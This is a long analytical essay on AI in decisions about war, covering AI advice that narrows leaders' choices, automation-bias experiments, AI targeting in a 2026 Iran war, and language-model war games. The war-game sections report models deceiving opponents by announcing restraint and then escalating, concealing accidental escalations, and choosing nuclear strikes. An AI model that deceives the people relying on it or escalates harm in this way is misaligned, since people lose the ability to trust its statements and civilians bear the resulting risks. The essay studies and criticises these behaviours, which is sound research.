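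A system built to keep NATO out of Estonia would have to respond to a conventional attack, so it couldn't wait for nuclear explosions. It would have to distinguish an attack from patrols and exercises, and NATO aircraft would probably be flying near Russia every day. A commitment device that might be tolerable for a weekend could therefore become very dangerous in a long confrontation. For example, a hypothetical 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch each day would mean a risk of about 3% over a month and about 31% over a year.

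Fear of an accident can also help the threatening state, since it gives the rival another reason to back down. But the threatening state would suffer from the accident too. It could add an override so that officials could stop a mistaken launch, although this could not recall a missile already in flight. A rival that knew about the override might also expect the leader to use it, which would weaken the threat.

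### Why leaders keep their hands free

Schwartz and Horowitz expect leaders to resist automating threats also because they dislike giving up personal control. The publicly known record supports this. Soviet leaders considered a publicly announced automatic mode when they greatly feared an American strike, but they did not adopt it. To follow Schelling's argument, leaders would have to give up their freedom to choose at the moment they are likely to value it most.

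Some leaders might still take the risk. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a state that was losing a conventional war might be tempted, as might one with vulnerable nuclear forces. N in the calculation above was a loss to the whole country, and an autocrat who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, after a defeat might care much less about that loss than his citizens would. He might also prefer a bluff, because it would keep the decision in his own hands.

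## The view that advice already shifts the decision to machines

A leader who refuses to automate a threat keeps the formal power to decide. Some researchers doubt that this power will matter much once AI prepares most of what the leader reads. They expect leaders to keep signing the orders, but fear that software will already have settled most of the important questions.

### How advice can narrow a choice

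In the example of the blockaded port, suppose the government's AI system can only advise. It sorts 20,000 intercepted messages overnight and passes on 30. It leaves out an order telling the rival's captains not to fire first, because the source has been wrong before. The leader reads that there is a 40% chance that the rival will fire on a convoy, and doesn't know that an experienced analyst who had seen the order might have halved that estimate.

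The system also ranks the options, with the convoy first and sanctions second. People tend to fixate on the first option they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) suggests that AI could reduce anchoring by widening the range of options. But a short ranked list could increase it, especially if the list omits an option such as a private offer through a neutral country.

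The software can also influence the pace of the decision. If it updates its forecast every ten minutes and shows the convoy's chances getting worse, a minister who wants to phone the neutral country has to argue for a delay as well as for the call.

Rejecting the advice may also be politically risky. Suppose a leader expects three times as much blame for a failure after overruling the system as for one after following it. If the leader cared only about avoiding blame, they would overrule the system only if they thought its chance of being right was below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. At 30%, they would still follow it, despite thinking it was probably wrong.

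Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that AI advice could shift even decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Leaders might formally stay in the loop but end up "merely endorsing" outputs they do not understand and cannot check.

Human advisers already shape leaders' decisions. Civil servants choose which reports reach a prime minister, and generals put their preferred plan first. But a leader can ask an official what she left out, compare her answer with that of a rival ministry, and dismiss her. A language model can also generate an explanation for its ranking of the options, but the explanation may not match how it produced the ranking. If several ministries use the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. Erskine and Miller think agencies are more likely to build separate systems, which might give a leader conflicting advice. That would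 be confusing in a crisis, but it would force the leader to choose.

### How far people defer to algorithms

Some experimental evidence on whether people defer to machines comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey, and the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make the groups more alike.

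Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice and could change their answer. These conditions varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

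The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and cadets in 3.9%. Using a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow the AI when it was wrong. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the public.

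The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or unwarranted distrust of a sound algorithm. Its rate was similar in both groups, at 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But they counted anyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice as having rejected it. This seems to include people who were right the first time and had no reason to switch, because the number of trials in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

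The finding on automation bias is more solid and is good news for armed forces. West Point's training may explain it, but the study cannot show this, because the cadets started out knowing more about AI and because AI tools spread widely between the two surveys. The study also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a system raises no alarm.

A president considering a blockade is more like a participant in the study's harder rounds, where one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the advice. The researchers left those rounds out of the test for automation bias. Participants also did not have to defend their answers to a parliament, as a president might.

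### Confidence over time, and the Petrov case

How much people defer to a technology may depend on how long they have used it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes people first overrating a technology (the automation bias period), then distrusting it (the trust gap period), and finally judging it accurately (the calibrated period).

Horowitz cites evidence that people can trust machines both too much and too little. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. But a survey from about a decade ago suggested that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.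 Distrust could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis if officers ignored software that had correctly recognised a false alarm. However, Horowitz thinks slight distrust of a missile-warning system could be a useful hedge against automation bias.

Horowitz presents these stages as a simplified model, and some technologies skip the early hype. Strategic advice might never reach the calibrated period, because a government makes few decisions about war and can rarely find out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

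Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is the most famous case of a person overruling a machine. He doubted the alert because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that expectation did not come from the system. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is less certain if Podvig is right that Soviet leaders expected to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

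A single case can show that an officer is able to reject a false warning, but not how often officers do so or whether people who overrule machines are usually right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Someone who knew only this case might conclude that officers should trust their machines more.

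### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) reports that American forces have used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Their main system is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude ranks the targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

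Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as ten times what was possible before. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army unit with twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This reduction may leave fewer people able to notice a mistake.

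Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate much the same. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making them.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Accounts differ on what part AI played. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who blamed human analysts for failing to notice that part of a military compound had become a school. Albergotti suggests AI might have prevented the strike by examining the satellite images more closely. In September,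 officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation listed overreliance on AI among several causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The others included outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets.

These accounts can be reconciled, since people may have made the original mistake while others relied on software to catch it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, explains that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at Cooper's headquarters then expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Zee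 News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding such errors and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Minab case supports part of the argument about advice, because the reviewers worked from the database and had little time to question it. But the pace was set by a human order, which software made it possible to carry out. Much of this account relies on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

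Targeting errors of this kind reveal little about the decision to go to war. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for Iran. Some of that analysis may have reached President Trump before he ordered the attack. Evidence about how the military chose its targets cannot show whether the analysis reached him or influenced him.

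AI may have affected leaders' view of the war less directly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that targeting systems are designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not assess whether more strikes will bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. If Feldstein is right, the software's output made the war look more successful than it was, even though it included no recommendation on whether to continue fighting.

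### Starting a war and answering for it

Erskine and Miller argue that researchers have paid too much attention to AI on the battlefield and too little to AI in decisions to start wars. They note that AI already contributes to such decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis. They think it will inevitably contribute more directly, partly because governments will want to match their rivals, though they acknowledge that this is still speculative.

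Part of their concern is that a language model can write as if it had weighed the reasons for and against an invasion, and leaders who take this for careful moral judgment may do less of the weighing themselves. Renic, whose work Erskine and Miller introduce, argues that relying on such systems prevents leaders from developing the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions about war. This claim is hard to test, and leaders without AI have often failed to ask those questions too.

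The argument about responsibility starts from the expectation that a government will justify going to war, both to other countries and to its own citizens. Britain, for example, held an official inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. If an opaque AI system had largely produced the case for war, a later inquiry might find its recommendation but no official who could explain it.

Software could improve the record in some ways, because it can log every input and output, while ministers sometimes settle important matters in conversations that nobody writes down. But a log would show only what the system recommended, not why the cabinet agreed.

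Erskine and Miller describe two proposals to address the problem. Logan would adapt the rules of evidence in international criminal law so that investigators could hold people accountable even without complete internal records. Sienknecht would have governments designate people to take responsibility for decisions that AI had influenced, with the support of an advisory oversight body. Someone who expected to take the blame would have a good reason to question the system beforehand. But the role could become a formality if that person did not understand the system or could not delay the decision.

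### When advice slows a rush to war

Advice from AI can also give leaders more to discuss. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked a group of technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that would suggest military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room, so the AI became "just another voice".

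An AI assistant could also challenge groupthink, the tendency of a close group to converge on one view without testing it. It might argue against the plan everyone favoured or point out an option nobody had mentioned. A junior official may hesitate to tell a president that an invasion will fail for fear of harming their career, but software doesn't face that risk. However, one participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Officials may find it harder to disagree with the system if they think it knows everything.

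Another approach is to use AI to explore how a crisis might develop without asking it what to do. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running simulated conflicts between nuclear powers hundreds of times under different conditions. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side faced defeat in a regional war, even though its survival as a state was not at risk. Decisive victories were rare. Keay doesn't treat these results as predictions, and language models' tendency to escalate in some simulations is a reason to be careful. But a leader who expected a quick victory might benefit from seeing many plausible ways the war could end in stalemate.

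Political leaders also often reject advice, and those who overrule their generals may have little trouble overruling an AI system. In October 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes on Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. In 2021 President Biden withdrew the last American troops from Afghanistan although senior commanders had favoured keeping about 2,500 there.

This reply works best against the fear that leaders will accept whatever the system puts first, and less well against the concern that the software chooses which evidence and options they see. Kennedy could reject the air strikes partly because other advisers had argued for a blockade. A leader can dismiss a recommendation, but may never learn about a report or an option that the software left out.

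### What a record of a crisis would have to show

A high approval rate would not prove that a system had taken over the decision. Suppose two governments each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 later prove sound and 20 unsound, and each government approves 80. The first approves 78 sound ones and 2 unsound ones, so its review catches most of the errors. The second approves 64 sound ones and 16 unsound ones, which is 80% of each kind and no better than choosing at random.

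Governments start too few wars to produce such a table, so investigators would need detailed records from a single crisis. They would need to know which options officials proposed before the system ranked them, what the system filtered out, and whether anyone asked to see what was removed. They would also need to know how long leaders spent on the decision and what happened when somebody objected.

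The clearest evidence for this view would be an error that changed the outcome. Suppose a faulty sensor led the system to move the convoy from third place to first in its ranking at noon, and by one o'clock the cabinet had switched from sanctions to the convoy, with no other new information and no discussion of why the ranking had changed. The system would then, in effect, have made the decision. If the minutes instead showed that ministers had asked about the change, found the faulty sensor and kept to sanctions, ministers would have kept real control.

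Governments may keep such records secret for decades, but they could run a similar test in exercises. They could insert a plausible but wrong recommendation into a war game to see whether ministers noticed, then repeat the test with human advisers for comparison. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. To check strategic decisions, governments would have to start keeping records before the crisis began.

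## Whether machines read an opponent's intentions better than leaders do

A good record of a crisis could show whether leaders checked a machine's advice about an opponent, but not whose judgment was better. If software reads opponents more accurately than leaders do, a leader who defers to it may be choosing well, and the argument from uncertain goals is much weaker. There are few direct comparisons on real opponents, so the evidence comes mostly from a Soviet intelligence programme of the 1980s, experiments in which language models play out imaginary crises, and historical research on how leaders misjudge each other.

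### The Soviet RYAN programme

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told Soviet intelligence officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence started a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to detect the preparations in time. Most of the public evidence about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, and from a review that a US presidential advisory board completed in 1990.

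RYAN included a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. According to the 1990 review, it used about 40,000 weighted factors, based on what KGB analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model set American power at 100. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the model reportedly put it at 45. They assumed that the United States might strike first if its lead grew large enough.

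The other part relied on officers abroad, who looked for signs of an attack. Those in London had to watch for lights on late in government buildings and for a rise in the price of donated blood, although British blood donors are not paid.

No Western government was planning the attack that RYAN was looking for. The model inferred intentions from measures of strength, but a state can be much stronger than its rival without wanting a war. Signs such as lights on late in a ministry were not much better evidence, since cleaners or a budget deadline could also explain them. Gordievsky recalled that officers who doubted the threat sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

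In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. KGB headquarters wrongly told its stations that American bases had gone on alert, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Soviet leaders did not order a strike, and historians still disagree about how seriously they took the danger.

RYAN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack, is weak evidence that leaders judge opponents better than machines do. The false belief that the West was planning an attack began with Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and the computer only expressed it as a number. A modern system could consider innocent explanations for signs such as office windows lit at night. But if a government built one to search for signs of attack, it might get the same stream of alarming reports, and might trust them more because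 a machine had produced them.

### Three language models in 21 crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a much more detailed test in February 2026. *AI Arms and Influence* describes games in which language models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

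Every turn, each model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

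Payne compared the forecasts with what the opponents did next.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | Expected too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | Expected too much aggression |

Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the scale makes large errors look small. Comprehensive sanctions count as 30 and a ground advance with sustained bombardment counts as 70, so a model that expected sanctions and met an invasion was still within 50 points. The paper also gives no simple baseline for comparison. Claude's score of 85 would be unimpressive if a rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last move" would have scored 90.

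The models also made some of their worst forecasts when the stakes were highest. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led GPT-5.2 by almost four points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched multiple nuclear strikes.

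Both forecasts relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved when it could still be cautious without risking defeat. The private information Fearon describes poses a similar problem, since a rival's past conduct may not show what it would do to avoid a defeat it has never faced. A government would most need a good forecast when its rival faced such a defeat.

### Deception and accidents

The models often failed to recognize when each other's announcements were misleading. At the lower levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had a record of its recent announcements and actions but did not adjust. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a passage in which Claude reasoned that its opponent expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. If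 one government used a model to mislead and another used a similar model to interpret, the second might be at a disadvantage.

The games also included accidents. When a model chose any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The game disclosed the accident only to the side whose action it had replaced. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider saying so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

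Attributing an unexpected escalation to the opponent's character was sometimes a reasonable guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents raise 10% of a rival's moves above what it announced. If the rival also goes beyond its announcements on purpose 60% of the time, only about 6% of its unexpected escalations are purely accidental. If it does so on purpose only 5% of the time, about two thirds are purely accidental. A good judge of opponents would react very differently to the same surprise from these two rivals. The assessments that Payne quotes attributed the escalation to the opponent's character without any such calculation.

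In one scenario, which resembled the attack that Andropov had feared, the models were told that an opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that they faced certain destruction unless they acted first. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and returned its forces to their starting positions on the first turn. Gemini de-escalated in response, though Claude later increased the pressure and won. In the same scenario against GPT-5.2, Gemini interpreted repeated warnings as cover for an attack and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. A government that bought one of these systems could not have predicted its reaction to a false alarm from how the other behaved.

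### Deadlines and the absence of concessions

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 played four of these against the other models and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with shorter deadlines. In the games with shorter deadlines, its typical peak of escalation rose from 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

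The deadlines may not explain all of this, because those games also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario, the leader was told that defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A person who read that briefing might also have escalated.

The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. Their most accommodating action was to return their forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of their choices. After a nuclear-level action of any kind, including a signal, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

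Payne finds the absence of concessions alarming, and suggests that the models may believe any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the scoring did not reward a compromise that left both sides safer. In some briefings, a leader who backed down would also lose their allies. The absence of concessions therefore shows that the models learned to play this game, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would advise a government that could gain from a settlement.

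The accidents also skewed the results, because they only made actions more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive action, though one of those actions was already a campaign of nuclear strikes.

### What the 95% figure means

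Reports of the study disagree about what happened in 95% of the games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) refers to signalling in its headline, while *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) refers to the use of nuclear weapons.

The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, or 20 of 21, and it gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use. But its count of tactical use includes every action numbered 450 or higher, and two of those actions are threats: the threat to destroy cities (850) and the final warning (950). Three times, a state made one of these threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon, though one side or both may have used one later in the same game. A nuclear strike therefore probably occurred in 17 to 20 games.

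The reports of nuclear use are roughly right, but they count games rather than individual decisions, and a game is included if either side crosses the nuclear threshold even once. According to the forum critique, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above that threshold in at most 11% of its moves.

### Other experiments with language models

In research that attracted attention in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in war games between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Their more relevant finding here, cited in Payne's paper, is that the models did not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

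In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes a model favour military intervention. He gave GPT-4o mini 640 short descriptions of a possible war, 100 times each, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The average was about 35. Strong support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. An economic shock of at least 5% of GDP lowered it by only 5 to 10 points, which should worry anyone concerned about lasting economic damage.

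None of the seven factors that Chupilkin varied concerned what the opponent wanted or how it would respond. The study shows what makes a model more likely to choose to fight, but a model that often chooses to fight could still read its opponent's intentions accurately. Most other studies of escalation have the same limitation.

Some of this willingness to escalate is easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated the war game from Rivera's study with simple changes that ordinary users can make to a model's prompt or settings, and escalation fell substantially. This is reassuring about recklessness but not about accuracy, since an instruction to be cautious gives a model no new information about the opponent and might even lead it to miss a real threat.

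The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, asking each model every version of a question five times. About half the scenarios were about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. In these scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

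Payne's results look very different, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. This is partly because Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's scoring and scenarios, and from one side's escalation provoking the other's.

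Jensen and colleagues found that the models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, the models recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could average many runs, but a minister who asked once might receive an unusual answer and not know it.

The answers also depended on which country had to decide. In identical scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This could reflect real differences in doctrine, and a quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But it could also reflect how people write about North Korea. A model advising South Korea on Pyongyang's next move would probably start from similar assumptions, and its users might mistake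 them for a conclusion from the latest intelligence.

### How far the experiments apply to real opponents

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games played by language models provide evidence about the models but little about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. The opponent in these games is another model, probably trained on much of the same text. Claude's success in predicting GPT-5.2's actions may therefore be weak evidence that it could predict Vladimir Putin's.

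Panda and Reddie also suggest why a model might misread real governments. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than de-escalation or accepting defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so few of those discussions reach a model's training data. If this explanation is right, a model that learned about governments from what they publish would tend to overestimate their resolve.

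The forecasts in Payne's study only partly fit this explanation, since Gemini predicted too much aggression but GPT-5.2 predicted too little. Even if the explanation is right, an intelligence agency could train a model on intercepts and records of private meetings, and that model might recognise a bluff that one trained on public material would miss.

Companies have released newer models than the three in Payne's games, and governments use systems with their own instructions, data and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that each model or system could behave differently and needs its own tests. The experiments are still relevant to AI that gives advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already shape human strategists' discussions.

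The greatest weakness of these studies for this question is that none compares the models' forecasts of an opponent with people's. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models'. Lamparth's study included experts, but it compared what they and the models chose to do. Without people forecasting the same opponent, it is unclear whether an average error of 85 points is better or worse than a foreign minister's would be.

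### Jervis on how leaders misperceive

There are also good reasons to doubt the foreign minister. The American political scientist Robert Jervis collected many of them in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which draws on diplomatic history and psychological experiments.

Jervis found that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. A leader who thinks a rival is hostile will take a military exercise as a threat and a peace offer as a trick. Leaders also tend to see other governments as more unified and deliberate than they are, so they see a plan in what was really a mistake or a quarrel between ministries. And they often assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If a rival then arms itself out of fear, they conclude that it is aggressive, because they think it knows they are no threat.

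The last of these mistakes can make the security dilemma much worse, because each side takes the other's fearful reaction as proof of hostility. RYAN followed this pattern, as Soviet leaders interpreted a Western military build-up as preparation for an attack.

Leaders can misjudge an opponent even after meeting him. Neville Chamberlain's impression after first meeting Hitler in September 1938 was that Hitler could be relied on to keep his word.

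A leader can also be right without having read the evidence well. Jervis discusses Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat who warned early about Nazi Germany. Vansittart decided that Hitler was aggressive within a few months of Hitler taking office, and he did not examine each later German action with an open mind. He was right about Hitler, but someone equally quick to see aggression could have been badly wrong about a different leader.

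Some of the models' mistakes look much like those of leaders. The models mistook accidents for deliberate acts, as Jervis would have expected leaders to do. GPT-5.2 also interpreted Claude's habit of going further than it had announced as poor self-control, apparently because GPT-5.2 was cautious itself, an error Payne calls projection. Models learn from human writing, so they may have learned human errors too. A leader who used a model to check a first impression might sometimes get the same mistake back in more confident language.

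But machines and leaders may not misread opponents equally often. A machine does not have to defend a policy it announced last year, and it can compare a hundred earlier crises within hours. A leader may know something from a private conversation that no database contains. Jervis shows that human judgment is a low standard to beat, and the simulations show that language models can fail in similar ways, but neither is enough to establish whether machines or leaders are more accurate.

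### A test on real opponents

Researchers could test this by asking machines and experts to forecast what real governments will do, recording the forecasts, and scoring them later. They would need questions with clear answers, such as whether a government will resume air strikes by 1 March or lift its export controls this year. Asking about past crises would be much easier, but a model may have been trained on accounts of how they ended.

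Testing how well people forecast is practical. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast the answers to about 500 questions, mostly about international affairs. A test of machines would need similar questions about opponents' choices. For a fair comparison, specialists on each country, and preferably officials who advise leaders, would have to answer them with the same information as the machine.

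Researchers could compare human and machine forecasts using the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that a rival will accept a ceasefire, and a machine gives 60%. If the rival refuses, the expert scores 0.8², or 0.64, and the machine scores 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, better than both, which shows why the test needs simple baselines and many questions.

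Suppose the machine is really better by 0.03 on average, and the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.25. Researchers would need about 280 independent questions before the average difference was twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck. Great powers do not make 280 decisions about war in a decade, so most of the questions would have to concern smaller choices, such as troop movements, sanctions and prisoner exchanges. Skill at forecasting these might not carry over to the gravest ones.

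Governments also need to know how an opponent would react to each option. In the blockade, they would want to forecast whether the rival will fire if a convoy sails and whether it will back down under sanctions. If they try only one of these policies, nobody can score the forecast for the other. And governments usually pick the policy their advisers expect to work, so the scored cases are unrepresentative. Researchers could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by having every forecaster answer both questions beforehand.

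A third group should consist of experts who see the machine's forecast before giving their own, because few governments would replace their advisers completely. Experts and the machine might do better together if they make different mistakes. They might do worse if the experts accept the machine's wrong forecasts and reject its correct ones.

Finally, the researchers should report separately on cases in which an opponent broke with its past behaviour. A system could forecast hundreds of routine decisions very well and still miss the one that starts a war. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's opponents had a long record of its restraint and were badly wrong when that restraint ended. If machines outperformed experts even in these cases, leaders would have much less reason to trust their own reading of a rival.

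## Whether rivals' promises of human control can be relied on

If a government is confident that people will decide whether a rival goes to war, it has less reason to fear being slower to act, and so less reason to hand its own decisions to AI. It may have this confidence even if it does not know what the rival wants. Since 2022, several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control, but most of these promises cover only nuclear weapons, and a rival has few ways to check whether a government keeps them.

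### Promises about nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that this was the first such promise by any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Later that year France, Britain and the United States made a similar promise in a joint working paper for the United Nations. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI, but a general promise of human control would cover AI too.

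The word "informing" makes these promises broad. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles is arguably critical to informing the decision, so a person would have to stay involved in the warning as well as the launch. It is unclear how much that person would have to do, and an officer who forwards the software's alert without checking it might count as involved.

The US State Department put almost the same words into an early draft of a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it wanted many countries to endorse. According to Shanahan, the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

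Vaddi says the United States spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024) reported that China had resisted for months, and that the Biden administration had issued a memorandum the month before forbidding the use of AI to get around launch procedures. Vaddi would not call the result an agreement, but the same sentence appeared in both governments' summaries of the meeting, which he takes as a sign of shared intent.

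That sentence is narrower than the American promise of 2022, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Under it, either country could let a model assess a missile warning and rank the possible responses, as long as a person made the final choice.

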